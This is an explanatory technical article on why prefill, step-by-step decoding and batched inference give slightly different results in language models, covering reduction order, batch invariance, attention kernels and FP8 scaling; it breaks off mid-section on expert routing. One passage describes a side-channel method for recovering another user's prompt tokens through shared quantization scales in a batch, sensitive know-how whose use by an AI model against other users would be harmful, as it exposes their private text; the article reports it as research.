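# Numerical differences between prefill, step-by-step decoding and batched inference in language models

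## How a language model is run, and why the order of addition matters

A large language model takes text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Training fixes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine those probabilities, but engineers can run the same model in many ways. They can process a whole text in one pass or produce it one token at a time. They can handle a request alone or alongside others, on one GPU (a graphics processor, the usual hardware for this work) or eight, using 16-bit or 32-bit numbers. In exact arithmetic, all of these would give the same probabilities. Real hardware rounds numbers, so the results differ slightly, usually too little to change the text but occasionally enough to change a word.

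Someone chatting with the model will rarely notice these numerical differences, but a researcher trying to reproduce a benchmark score may, and so may an engineer whose misuse detector uses the model's activations (the intermediate numbers inside the network). Safety testing also relies on the assumption that users get the same model that passed the tests. Two copies with identical weights can still differ in their serving path, the route from request to reply, which includes the use of prefill or decoding, the batch, the GPU programs, the number format and the hardware.

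### One request on a server

Most language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. Each token enters as a list of numbers, called a vector, and every layer transforms that vector, mostly by matrix multiplication, in which each output number is a sum of thousands of products. Each layer also has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens. For every token, the layer computes two more vectors, a key and a value. To process a new token, the layer scores it against the keys of the earlier tokens and adds up their values, weighted by score. The model therefore computes many long sums, some over the numbers in a vector and some over the tokens in the text.

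Gordic's *Inside vLLM* traces a request through vLLM, an open-source inference engine. A new request waits in a queue until the scheduler selects it. During prefill, the engine runs all the prompt's tokens through the model in one parallel pass, which produces the first token of the reply. That pass also produces keys and values for every prompt token, which the engine keeps in GPU memory as the KV cache. Each decoding step then feeds in only the newest token, reads the stored keys and values for everything before it, adds that token's keys and values to the cache, and produces one more token. Decoding continues until the model emits a stop marker or the reply reaches its length limit.

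Prefill keeps the GPU's arithmetic units busy. Decoding mostly waits for memory because, as *GAUSS* (Bharadwaj, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) explains, each step has to fetch all the weights and the whole cache to produce a single token. One fetch of the weights can serve thirty requests as well as one, so servers decode many requests together in a batch. Early systems waited for every request in a batch to finish before admitting new ones. Current engines use continuous batching, in which finished requests leave and waiting requests join after each step. The other requests in a batch can therefore change from token to token, depending on when other users send them. These requests change the shape of the computation, but no text leaks between them, since vLLM lays the sequences end to end and masks them so that each attends only to its own tokens.

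Engines use several other techniques for speed, and each adds another possible way of computing the same token. Chunked prefill cuts a long prompt into pieces and runs them in successive steps, often alongside other requests' decoding, so that one long prompt does not delay the other requests. Prefix caching stores the keys and values of an opening that many prompts share, such as an operator's standing instructions, and reuses them. Bharadwaj and colleagues report that in busy periods most requests reuse a large shared opening, so a reply can depend on keys and values the server computed for someone else's request in an earlier batch.

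In speculative decoding, a faster method drafts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in one pass. The rule for accepting drafts leaves the output probabilities unchanged in exact arithmetic, but vLLM's *Speculative Decoding* lists floating-point precision and batch size as reasons the output may change. Tensor parallelism splits each layer's computation across several GPUs and adds up the partial results.

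A model can also process the same text twice in different ways. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, describe this in reinforcement learning, where one engine generates a reply token by token and another then processes the finished reply in parallel. Something similar happens when a researcher feeds a saved transcript back through a model to record its activations. The tokens that the model originally produced by decoding now go through something like prefill.

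### Number formats and a small sum

A floating-point number is stored in binary scientific notation. The exponent sets the scale, and the mantissa holds the digits. More exponent bits give a wider range, and more mantissa bits give finer steps within it.

| Format | Exponent bits | Stored mantissa bits | Largest value | Next number above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 1.0078 |
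| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | about 1.00098 |
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 1.00000012 |

BF16, which Google introduced, has the range of FP32 in half the space. That makes training much less likely to fail through overflow, and Qi and colleagues describe it as the de facto standard for training large models. But BF16 is coarse, with only 128 different values from 1 up to 2.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes an example small enough to work by hand, in which 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 are added in BF16. The exact sum is 1.0043. The nearest numbers BF16 can represent are 1.0 and 1.0078, and their midpoint is about 1.0039.

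- Small numbers first: 0.0016 + 0.0027 = 0.0043, which BF16 stores with little error because its steps are much finer near zero. Adding 1.0 gives 1.0043. That is past the halfway point, so it rounds up to 1.0078.
- Starting from 1.0: 1.0 + 0.0016 = 1.0016, which rounds to 1.0, and the 0.0016 has vanished. Then 1.0 + 0.0027 = 1.0027, which rounds to 1.0 again.

In FP32 both orders give the same number, very close to 1.0043.

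Floating-point addition is not associative, so (a + b) + c may not equal a + (b + c). Using more bits makes the differences smaller but doesn't eliminate them. Yuan and colleagues also add 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2, and the order changes the last bits even in FP32. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 Thinking Machines article by Horace He, includes a more extreme example, in which eight numbers whose true sum is zero gave 102 different totals when shuffled and added 10,000 times.

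The hand-worked sum overstates the effect of addition order within a single matrix multiplication. According to *Numerical accuracy* (2021), a documentation page for PyTorch, the software library used in much of this work, products of 16-bit matrices usually keep their running total in FP32, although some GPUs reduce a few intermediate totals to 16 bits. Two FP32 totals that differ only in their last bits will nearly always round to the same BF16 number. Occasionally they fall on either side of the halfway point between two BF16 numbers and round to values one BF16 step apart. A model rounds so many numbers per token that this will happen to some of them.

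At the end of each pass, the model gives every candidate token a score, called a logit. Under greedy decoding (the setting "temperature 0"), the engine always picks the token with the highest logit, so rounding changes the text only where it can overturn the logit margin, the gap between the two leading candidates. Yuan and colleagues show the probabilities at one such point for two BF16 runs on the same question. In one run, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91%; in the other, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The first pair corresponds to a logit gap of 0.125, which is exactly one BF16 step for scores between 16 and 32, and the second pair is practically a tie. A single rounding step would be enough to account for the change. Every later token builds on the changed one, so the two replies usually diverge after such a token flip.

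### Three meanings of "the same result"

People who complain that a model is not deterministic can mean three different things, and a cure for one may leave the others untouched.

Run-to-run determinism means that repeating exactly the same computation gives the same bits. Horace He argues that a language model's forward pass normally has this property on a GPU. Some kernels (a kernel is a GPU program that carries out one operation) add numbers in whatever order their threads finish, which is unpredictable, but a forward pass normally uses none of them. When he multiplied the same two BF16 matrices 1,000 times, he got identical bits every time. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, agree that forward-pass kernels avoid such additions. Horace He therefore argues that unpredictable thread order, a popular explanation of varying replies, is mostly the wrong explanation for inference.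 He quotes a passage giving this explanation that appears in the paper by Yuan and colleagues. His argument doesn't undermine their measurements, because their runs differed in GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, all of which can change the order of addition regardless of thread timing.

Batch invariance means that a request gets the same output bits whatever else is in its batch. Most standard kernels lack it. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why with a row of four numbers and two processors. If the row is alone, the kernel splits it to keep both processors busy and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If three other rows arrive, each processor can take whole rows, and the kernel computes a + b + c + d from left to right. The other rows have changed the reduction order, which is the order and grouping of the additions. In He's test of the same effect, multiplying one row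 of a matrix alone gave results that differed by as much as 1,669 from those for the same row in a batch. The absolute size means little, because He's inputs ran from −1,000 to 1,000 and each output summed 4,096 products that largely cancelled. Repeating the script gave the same discrepancy each time, so the computation was repeatable but not batch-invariant.

Agreement across hardware and software versions is the hardest to get. PyTorch's developers do not promise bitwise identical results between releases, or even between individual code changes. NVIDIA offers a setting that makes sums match across its GPU models by sorting the inputs into fixed ranges of exponent before adding them, but it makes large sums take 20% to 30% longer and covers only that operation in one library. The number of GPUs can also change the result, because tensor parallelism splits a sum into one part per device.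 *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* describes the usual arrangement in reinforcement learning, where the training engine runs without tensor parallelism and the generating engine uses several GPUs. Even engines built for repeatable output do not guarantee agreement across all these changes. Zhao and colleagues exclude changes of hardware, kernel version, number format and tensor-parallel degree from their guarantee, and according to *Reproducibility*, vLLM's settings for reproducible output work only on the same hardware and the same vLLM version.

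A server can repeat its own work exactly and still look random to a user. Given the same requests, arriving at the same times and grouped in the same way, it returns the same bits. But a user controls only one of those requests. The others determine the batch size, which determines the reduction order, so the same request can return different results. Setting the temperature to 0 or fixing the random seed does not prevent this.

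Horace He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters 1,000 times at temperature 0, and got 80 different replies. The first 102 tokens were identical in all of them. At the 103rd, 992 replies began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 replies were identical. vLLM now has a batch-invariant mode, which its *Batch Invariance* page still labels a beta.

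A server may give every request a repeatable answer while its prefill and decoding still disagree with each other in the last bits. Batch invariance as He defines it rules this out, because the thousandth token of a text must get the same sums whether the 999 tokens before it are already in the cache or are processed in the same pass. Gond and colleagues use a weaker requirement, under which prefill may add in a different order from decoding as long as each token position gets the same treatment on every run. That is enough for a repeatable benchmark, but not for comparing activations recorded from transcripts with activations from live generation.

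### What kinds of evidence there are

Analyzing kernels can show that two serving paths add in different orders, and sometimes that their results cannot differ, but not how often a reply will change. To measure that, researchers run the same requests twice. Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests one at a time and then again under load. Replies typically matched for hundreds of tokens but hardly agreed after the first differing token. Paired runs like this locate that token well, but comparing later tokens no longer measures rounding, because the two runs are continuing different texts.

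Sweeps over serving settings measure how much benchmark scores can change. Yuan and colleagues, for example, tested twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. Because several settings change at once in a sweep, it is harder to tell why a score moved. Scores and output text are also only indirect evidence about activation monitors, since activations can shift while the text stays the same. The direct test is to train a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input, on one serving path and run it on another.

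Reinforcement learning provides another kind of evidence, because two engines compute probabilities for the same tokens with what should be the same weights. The gap between those probabilities measures the numerical difference directly. A collapsed training run is weaker evidence, since runs collapse for other reasons too. Engineering fixes give the best evidence about causes. When He changed the kernels, the 80 different replies became one, which left little room for another explanation. Auditors of deployed services start with the least information, because they may not know the provider's hardware or software. *DiFR (2025)* notes that exact comparison works when the model, implementation and device are all fixed, but that real deployments often mix engines, custom kernels and GPU types. Auditors then have to distinguish ordinary rounding from a real change to the model.

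## What the kernels do differently when the batch or the cache changes

A popular explanation for varying replies is that GPU threads finish in an unpredictable order, and this does happen. An H100, a common data-center GPU, has 132 cores (NVIDIA calls them streaming multiprocessors). If 100 of them each add a number to the same total, an operation called an atomic add includes every number exactly once, but in whatever order the cores finish.

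Inference can do without atomic adds. According to Thinking Machines, a batch usually has enough rows for each core to handle whole rows, so no two cores add to the same total. When there are too few rows, a kernel can split a 100-number sum into five sums of 20, give each to a core, and add the five results in a set order. This barely reduces speed, so most libraries now work this way. The main exception in language models is the backward pass of FlashAttention, a widely used family of attention kernels, but this pass runs only in training.

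The two matrix tests described earlier fit this account. Repeating the same multiplication always gave the same result, but a row computed alone differed from the same row computed in a batch. Both tests cover only one operation at one size, and Thinking Machines acknowledges that a few matrix-multiplication routines do not repeat exactly. But the one-row test shows that batch size can change a result without any difference in timing. This mechanism isn't specific to GPUs, so servers using CPUs or Google's TPUs should have the same problem.

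### Splitting a sum to keep the cores busy

Many of a transformer's operations, such as adding two vectors or applying an activation function, treat each number separately, so they have no long sum to reorder. On a single GPU, the three operations that do contain long sums are RMSNorm, matrix multiplication and attention.

RMSNorm is the simplest. It rescales each token's vector so that its entries have a typical size of about one, before a learned weight adjusts them. For a vector x with d entries and weights w, the output is

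yᵢ = wᵢ · xᵢ / √( (x₁² + … + x_d²)/d + ε )

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Only the sum of squares, with several thousand terms, has an order to change. If that sum changes in its last bits, the divisor may change too, and with it the rounding of any entry in the vector.

The natural way to run RMSNorm on many tokens is to assign each row, meaning one token's vector, to a single core. If the batch grows from 200 rows to 2,000, each core processes more rows in turn but still adds up each row the same way. If the batch shrinks to four rows, 128 of 132 cores are idle. An engineer who cares about speed will then split each row across several cores, which regroups the additions, as in the earlier example with a row of four numbers.

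Gond and colleagues list the default RMSNorm kernels of vLLM and SGLang (another open-source inference engine) as not batch-invariant. vLLM also has a batch-invariant version, in which each group of threads handles one whole row, no matter how few rows there are.

### Matrix multiplication

In a matrix multiplication, the input has one row for each token in the pass, and each output number is a sum of K products, one for each entry in a row. A decoding step for 30 requests has 30 rows, while the prefill of a 2,000-token prompt has 2,000. Kernels cut the output into rectangular tiles, often 128 by 128, and give each tile to a core. If each core computes every sum in its tile in full, the number of tiles doesn't affect the order of addition.

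Too few tiles leave cores idle, as too few rows did in RMSNorm. In Thinking Machines' example, a 1,024 by 1,024 output gives only 64 tiles. Kernels usually address this with split-K, in which two or more cores each add up part of the K products for the same tile and the kernel then combines the partial sums.

On a GPU with 132 cores, a layer with 4,096 outputs needs only 32 tiles of 128 by 128 for one decoding request, which leaves 100 cores idle. A batch of 128 requests still needs only 32 tiles, because all the requests fit in one row of tiles. A prefill of 1,024 tokens needs 256 tiles, more than enough to occupy every core. There is therefore reason for the library to split the sums in decoding but not in prefill, even though the weights are the same and the token may be too.

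Even without split-K, the order of addition can change inside a tile. GPUs multiply matrices with tensor cores, circuits that process a small block of numbers in one instruction. Different instructions handle blocks of different shapes, and they may add up their products in different orders. Using an instruction built for 256 rows on a batch of 32 would waste seven eighths of the work, so a library switches to a smaller one. At batch size one, the fastest kernels usually don't use tensor cores.

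Most of these kernels have a weaker property, which Zhao and colleagues and Gond and colleagues both call position invariance. If the total size of the batch stays the same, a row's output is the same, bit for bit, wherever the row sits in the batch. The result can therefore depend on how many tokens other users contribute, but not on what they wrote or the order of the requests. A few kernels lack this property. Stream-K, a matrix-multiplication method, balances the load by splitting the sums at different points for different tiles, so moving a request to another row can change its result.

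### Attention with a partly filled cache

Attention adds another kind of sum, one that runs over the tokens of the text and gets longer as the text does. Call the scores for one token s₁, s₂ and so on, and the corresponding values v₁, v₂ and so on. The output is the average of the values, weighted by e^s. FlashAttention computes this average block by block and keeps three running quantities: the highest score so far (m), the total weight (ℓ) and the weighted sum of values (a). When a new block raises the highest score from m to m′, the updates are

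ℓ′ = e^(m − m′) · ℓ + Σ e^(sⱼ − m′)

a′ = e^(m − m′) · a + Σ e^(sⱼ − m′) · vⱼ

with the sums running over the tokens in the new block. At the end, the kernel divides a by ℓ. Subtracting the maximum prevents overflow, and in exact arithmetic it cancels out. In finite precision, the block boundaries decide which terms the kernel adds together first and which maximum it uses to scale them.

The boundaries between blocks of tokens can depend on how much of the text is already in the cache. Thinking Machines gives an example with blocks of 32 tokens. If the kernel processes 80 cached tokens separately from 48 new ones, the cached tokens take three blocks, the last half full, and the new ones take two. If all 128 tokens are new, they fill four blocks exactly.

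| How the 128 tokens arrive | Blocks, by token number |
|---|---|
| 80 cached, then 48 new | 1–32, 33–64, 65–80, 81–112, 113–128 |
| 128 new | 1–32, 33–64, 65–96, 97–128 |

If the cache ends at token 80, a kernel that handles cached and new tokens separately puts token 81 in a different block, even if the two tokens would share a block in one continuous sequence. One attention kernel in vLLM, written in the GPU language Triton, has a loop that covers only the cached context. On a server, the cache boundary is where the last chunk of a long prompt ended or where the prompt stopped matching a shared opening, and both can depend on other people's requests. Writing the new keys and values into the cache before attention starts avoids this difference, because the kernel then always works on one continuous sequence.

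### Split-KV

Attention work is harder to divide during decoding than during prefill. In prefill, a kernel can divide it among hundreds or thousands of query tokens (the tokens now being processed). In a decoding step, each request has only one query token, so the work divides only by request and by key-value head. (Attention runs several heads in parallel, and in many recent models groups of them share keys and values.) *Sequence-Aware Split Heuristic to Mitigate SM Underutilization* (Llopart Font, Hernando and España-Bonet, 2026) points out that eight such units of work occupy about 6% of the cores on an H100. Llama 3 70B has eight key-value heads, so spreading it over eight GPUs leaves each GPU with a single unit when there is only one request.

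When the cache is long, kernels use split-KV so that one core doesn't have to process all of it while the others sit idle. They split the cached keys and values into pieces, compute ℓ and a for each piece on different cores, and combine the results. If a 1,000-token cache is split into four pieces, each core processes 250 tokens.

The number four comes from the number of idle cores, which depends on the batch. The source code of FlashAttention-2, in a copy on Hugging Face, contains the exact rule. If the units of work already fill at least 80% of the available slots, the kernel doesn't split. Otherwise, it calculates how fully each possible number of pieces would occupy the GPU and picks the smallest number that reaches at least 85% of the best occupancy. A comment in the code gives an example with 48 units on 108 cores. Splitting each unit in two makes 96, which occupy 89% of the cores.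 Splitting each in three makes 144, which need two rounds and occupy only 67% on average.

The same rule shows what happens to one request as a server fills up. Take Llama-3.1-8B, which has eight key-value heads, on a GPU with 108 cores, with about 1,000 cached tokens for every request. (The code counts each core twice, because these kernels run in small groups of threads, so there are 216 slots.)

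| Requests in the batch | Units before splitting | Pieces | Cached tokens in each piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | seven of 128, one of 104 |
| 8 | 64 | 3 | 384, 384, 232 |
| 22 | 176 | 1 | 1,000 |

A request that starts on a quiet server and finishes on a busy one could go through all three arrangements within a single reply.

Later versions of FlashAttention use different rules for splitting the cache. FlashAttention-4 sets the number of pieces by dividing the number of cores by the number of units and applying a few caps, so doubling the batch roughly halves the number of pieces. FlashAttention-3 never splits a cache of 512 tokens or fewer. Llopart Font and colleagues found that this made the kernel slower on short caches than on long ones. With one key-value head per GPU, it took 13.7 microseconds for 512 tokens and 12.0 for 2,048, because it split only the longer cache.

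One patch splits a cache of about 512 tokens into three pieces when there are fewer than four units of work, which reduced the running time to 11.4 microseconds. Its only purpose is speed, but it also regroups the additions. Before the patch, the cache of a request with 512 cached tokens stayed in one piece whatever the batch size. With the patch and one key-value head per GPU, the same cache is split into three pieces in a batch of three but stays in one piece in a batch of four. A routine update like this can make an engine's results depend on the batch when they didn't before, and the release notes may mention only the speed.

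Thinking Machines proposes fixing the size of the pieces and letting their number vary. With a size of 256, a cache of 1,000 tokens splits into pieces of 256, 256, 256 and 232, with cuts after tokens 256, 512 and 768 regardless of what else is in the batch. If the cache is instead divided into equal parts, the cuts depend on the number of parts. Four parts put them after tokens 250, 500 and 750, while three put them near tokens 333 and 667.

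Always using four pieces also fails, because the size of the pieces then depends on the length of the text being processed. When the model decodes the 500th token of a text, the cache holds 500 entries including the token's own, so its sum is divided into four pieces of 125. If the model instead processes that token during the prefill of a 1,000-token text, each piece has 250 entries, and the token uses only the first two pieces. With a fixed piece size of 256, the token's sum is divided into pieces of 256 and 244 in both cases. Not splitting the sum at all is just as consistent, but slow when a long text runs in a small batch.

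### Choosing a kernel by looking at the batch

Even if every kernel added numbers in a fixed order, the output could still depend on the batch, because an engine has several kernels for the same job and switches between them. *DETENT* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined the code that makes this choice in vLLM and SGLang under standard settings.

| Operation | What the engine chooses | What the choice depends on |
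|---|---|---|
| Attention (FlashAttention-3) | number of pieces, width of the key blocks | composition of the whole batch |
| Matrix multiplication | kernel from NVIDIA's cuBLAS library | shape of the matrices |
| Mixture-of-experts layer | row in a table of tuned settings | number of tokens in the batch |
| All-reduce | algorithm | number of bytes to send |

The width of the key blocks matters for the same reason as in the 80-and-48 example. In *tile_size.h*, a source file of FlashAttention-3 (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024), the width for a head size of 64 is 128 tokens when the kernel applies a causal mask, which hides later tokens from earlier ones, and 192 tokens when it does not. A text of 1,000 tokens therefore takes eight blocks with the mask and six without it. The file doesn't show when the mask is on, but FlashAttention-2's code turns it off if no request in the batch has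 more than one query token, since the newest token has no later tokens to hide. If FlashAttention-3 does the same, a single request entering prefill would be enough to change the block width for every request that is decoding in that batch.

A mixture-of-experts layer contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Its speed depends heavily on tile sizes, so engineers tune it in advance for a range of batch sizes and store the best settings in a table. SGLang's tuning covers 18 token counts, with 1,920 possible configurations for each. At run time, the engine uses the settings for the token count closest to that of the current batch.

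Under tensor parallelism, an all-reduce adds up the partial results from several GPUs. In Llama-3.1-70B each token contributes 8,192 two-byte numbers, so one decoding request sends about 16 kilobytes, 64 requests send about a megabyte, and an 8,000-token prefill sends more than 100 megabytes. The fastest algorithm depends on the size, and different algorithms may add the GPUs' contributions in different orders. In the classic ring algorithm, running totals pass around a circle of GPUs. Different parts of the data start at different GPUs, so the order of addition varies across the data. Zhao and colleagues and Gond and colleagues both list the ring algorithm as depending even on a request's position in the batch. With two GPUs the order doesn't matter, since a + b equals b + a even in floating point, but with three or more it can change the result.

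The batch affects this code at only a few points. Xin and colleagues rewrote the selection code as a program that a solver could analyze and traced every path from the batch to a choice. For FlashAttention-3 on Llama-3.1-70B, the program had 8,076 intermediate values and made 26 choices, only three of which depended on the batch. For the mixture-of-experts layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, 16 choices depended on the batch, 14 of them only through the token count, which selects the row of the table. Their fix works by holding a few such numbers constant, and it slows inference far less than the engines' deterministic modes do.

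### Why 100 tokens plus 50 is not the same as 150

The same analysis explains why prefill and decoding give different results. Using the same text and weights, Xin and colleagues compare a request that prefills 100 tokens and then decodes 50 with one that prefills all 150. Following the 150th token through both computations shows where the additions differ.

In the full prefill, that token is one of 150 rows in every matrix product, or more if the engine adds other requests to the pass. In decoding, it is one row among however many requests are being decoded. The library may use a different tile shape, tensor-core instruction, or number of splits along K in the two cases.

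In attention, the kernel groups the token's keys into different blocks in prefill and decoding. With a kernel that handles the cache separately, in blocks of 32, the full prefill needs five blocks for 150 tokens. Decoding needs six, five for the 149 cached tokens and one for the new token. With FlashAttention-3's block widths for a head size of 64, the full prefill would use a block of 128 and one of 22, while decoding with the mask off would fit all 150 tokens into a single block of 192. Decoding might also split the cache if the text were longer than 512 tokens.

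The differences then spread through the cache. By the time the model reaches the 150th token, it has computed the keys and values of tokens 101 to 149 one step at a time, and each may differ in its last bits from what a full prefill would have stored. Even the first 100 tokens aren't guaranteed to match, because the library may use different kernels for a pass with 100 rows than for one with 150. Each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input, so a difference in an early layer reaches all the later ones.

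A prefix cache can produce the same effect within prefill. If the server has already cached the first 64 tokens of a prompt, it computes only the rest. The boundary between cached and newly computed tokens changes from day to day, depending on what other users have sent. In replayed transcripts and reinforcement-learning runs, the 100-plus-50 case occurs for practically every token the model wrote.

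### How much of this can be read from the code

Changing the order of addition does not always change the result. When Xin and colleagues compared some of these alternatives, two block widths at a head size of 64 disagreed on 31 of 32 log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to tokens). But on Qwen3-30B-A3B, all 18 tuned mixture-of-experts configurations gave results bit-for-bit identical to those of the configuration that SGLang's deterministic mode uses. Perhaps those configurations divide the output differently but add the terms of each sum in the same order. Xin and colleagues say that the two cases can't be told apart from the source code and that which one applies varies between deployments.

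They also tested whole engines. They ran a request at temperature 0 in a reference batch, ran it again under changed conditions, and compared the bits of its first 16 log-probabilities. Of the 26 comparisons, 14 changed the other requests in the batch, four moved the request to another row, six changed how much of the prompt came from the prefix cache, and two repeated the same batch as a check. With standard settings, this is how many comparisons showed a difference:

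| Model | SGLang | vLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 9 of 26 | 19 of 24 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 5 of 26 | 2 of 23 |

Some of the comparisons did not apply in vLLM. The results vary widely for two engines running the same models on the same type of GPU. In three of the four combinations, most changes of batch left the output unchanged, so it would have been wrong to conclude from the code that any change of batch changes the output. Testing every kernel configuration isn't practical either. FlashAttention-3 alone has 18,472 of them for a head size of 128 in BF16, and Xin and colleagues estimate that measuring each one once would occupy a four-GPU machine for nearly five days.

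These tests also check only whether bits differ, so a discrepancy in the last bit of one log-probability counts as much as a completely different sentence.

Theory gives only a loose upper limit on the size of these discrepancies. By a standard result in numerical analysis, the error from adding n numbers one at a time is at most about n − 1 times the maximum relative error of a single rounding, multiplied by the total of the numbers' absolute values. For 4,096 products added in FP32, two different orders can therefore disagree by at most about 0.05% of that total. In the one-row test from Thinking Machines, the absolute values in each sum total about two billion, so the limit would have allowed a discrepancy of around a million. The largest was 1,669, less than one part in a million of the total.

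The difference in a single sum is tiny, and rounding the result to BF16 will usually erase it. But a model computes millions of such sums for each token, and how the surviving differences grow or cancel from layer to layer can't be determined from the kernel code alone, because it depends on the trained weights and the text. The logit margin that a difference would have to exceed to change the top-ranked token also depends on them.

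## Causes beyond the order of addition: shared scales, expert routing and recurrent layers

Serving paths can differ in more than the order of addition. An engine may round a number differently depending on later text or another user's input. A difference in the last bit of a number can send a token through a different part of the network. A few recent designs also use an approximation in prefill but not in decoding.

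Such differences largely cancel over thousands of test questions if they are noise that averages zero, but not if they are a systematic shift in one direction.

### Numbers that share a scale

Engines often store numbers in 8 bits to save time and memory. E4M3, a common FP8 format, has four exponent bits and three mantissa bits, and its positive values range from 2⁻⁹ (about 0.002) to 448. Activations can cover a much wider range, so the engine divides a group of them by a shared scale before rounding and multiplies by the scale afterwards. The largest number in the group usually determines the scale, so the rounding of each number depends on the others. In BF16, the rounding of one number can't affect another in this way because every number has its own exponent.

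MXFP8, a format that NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs support in hardware, stores numbers in groups of 32 that share a power-of-two scale. According to NVIDIA's *mxfp8 attention scaling*, the groups run along whichever dimension the matrix multiplication sums over. Attention compares a query with a key by summing over the entries of one token's vector, so each group stays within a token. It averages the values by summing over tokens, so each group there contains the same vector entry from 32 consecutive tokens.

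During prefill, some of those 32 tokens may come after the one being processed. The causal mask gives them zero weight, but they still affect the scale. *A Masked Future Is Not a Hidden Future* (Patel, Jain and Bhalla, 2026) gives an example that can be worked by hand. Counting from zero, token 47 belongs to the block of tokens 32 to 63. Suppose it gives equal weight, 1/48, to each of tokens 0 to 47. One entry of the value vectors is 2⁻²⁰ (about a millionth) at token 32, can be anything at token 55, and is zero at every other token. Since token 55 comes after token 47, that entry of token 47's output should be 2⁻²⁰/48 whatever the value at token 55.

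The scale is the smallest power of two that brings the largest value in the block down to 448 or less.

| Value at token 55 | Scale | Token 32 divided by the scale | After rounding to FP8 | Output at token 47 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2⁻²⁸ | 256 | 256 | 2⁻²⁰/48 |
| 1 | 2⁻⁸ | 2⁻¹² | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, 2⁻¹² is less than half the smallest positive FP8 value, so it rounds to zero. Most values would lose no precision from such a change of scale, because dividing by a different power of two only shifts the exponent. Only values much smaller than the largest in their group are at risk.

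Patel and colleagues looked for this effect in Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base with two tests. In the first, they kept the text and its length the same but multiplied every value vector after a chosen point by 1,024 in every layer. The matrices kept their shapes, so any change at an earlier position had to come from the later values. With the standard MXFP8 kernel, the logits changed at every earlier position that shared a block with altered values. With BF16 attention, those logits stayed bit-for-bit identical. Multiplying by 1,024 is deliberately extreme, so this test shows that the dependence exists but not how often it matters in ordinary text.

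The second test removed the later text altogether. At 163,840 sampled positions, the researchers compared the most likely next token after a pass over the full text with the one after a pass that stopped at that position. Removing text also changes the matrix shapes, so some disagreement comes from ordinary rounding, and BF16 shows roughly how much. These are the results for Qwen3-4B-Base with texts of about 32,000 tokens:

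| Attention | Top token differed | Share of positions | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard MXFP8 | 681 | 0.416% | 0.000465 |
| Repaired MXFP8 | 34 | 0.021% | 0.000023 |
| BF16 | 25 | 0.015% | 0.000007 |

The repaired kernel still multiplies in FP8, but it gives each token in a partly visible block its own scale. This cut the disagreements twentyfold, so the shared scales caused most of them, not the low precision of 8-bit numbers. On texts of about 4,000 tokens, the repaired kernel produced fewer disagreements than BF16 (58 against 97). Both passes in this test are prefills, so the figures don't include any differences from decoding with a cache.

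The leak is systematic, and a model can learn to exploit it. MatX's *Future leakage in block-quantized attention* described the problem earlier in MXFP4, a 4-bit format. MatX trained two models with a billion parameters each, one with the leak and one without, and measured their loss (how badly they predict the next token) on new text. The leaky model's loss was 2.56 when it processed whole texts in parallel but 2.66 when it processed them one token at a time. The loss of the model without the leak was 2.64 both ways. An unusually large value later in a block can turn earlier small values into zeros, and the leaky model had learned to use those zeros to predict upcoming words. Those words don't exist yet during decoding, so scoring the leaky model on complete texts would overestimate how well it writes.

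The 8-bit version may be harder to exploit. Patel and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model from scratch with leaky MXFP8, and its loss was slightly worse than with BF16, so they saw no sign that the leak helped. The extra disagreements remained after training. At 32,000 tokens, the top token differed 64 times, compared with 15 for BF16.

### When one request changes the rounding of another

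In ordinary FP8, as NVIDIA describes it, one scale covers an entire tensor (a block of numbers that the GPU handles together), which includes values from every request in the batch. If the engine computes that scale as it runs, one request with a large activation makes the rounding coarser for all the others.

Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Quantamination*, found that this was the default in vLLM's online FP8 mode and in the run-time quantization tools of PyTorch and ONNX Runtime, another inference program. SGLang offered it as an option. In the 8-bit integer version, the step between neighboring values is

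step = (largest activation − smallest activation) / 255

Suppose the activations in a batch run from −1 to 1. The quantization step is about 0.0078, and an activation of 0.03 rounds to 0.031. If another user's request adds an activation of 20 to the batch, the step grows to 0.082 and the 0.03 rounds to zero.

When a batch shares one scale, a result can depend on what other users wrote as well as how many tokens they contributed. The attention mask doesn't prevent this, because the leak happens outside attention. Foerster and colleagues exploited the leak by putting an attacker's request in a batch with a victim's and recording small changes in the log-probability of the attacker's top token. By testing which candidate words would produce those changes, they recovered 99.6% to 100% of the victim's tokens. They used batches of only two requests. Larger batches and mixed hardware would add noise,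 although an attacker could fill the remaining places with copies of a single request.

The shift is the same every time for a fixed set of neighbors. It may look random over a day of varied traffic, but its size depends on what people are sending. Using one scale per tensor also makes prefill and decoding differ, because the prefill scale covers all the tokens of a prompt and a decoding scale covers only the newest token of each request. Computing a separate scale for each token removes the dependence on neighbors without using more bits, and many serving modes already do this. Scales fixed in advance also remove the dependence.

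### A different choice of experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, a small matrix called the router gives every expert a score s for the current token. The layer uses only the K experts with the highest scores, and its output is

y = Σ gᵢ · Eᵢ(x), with gᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / Σ e^(sⱼ)

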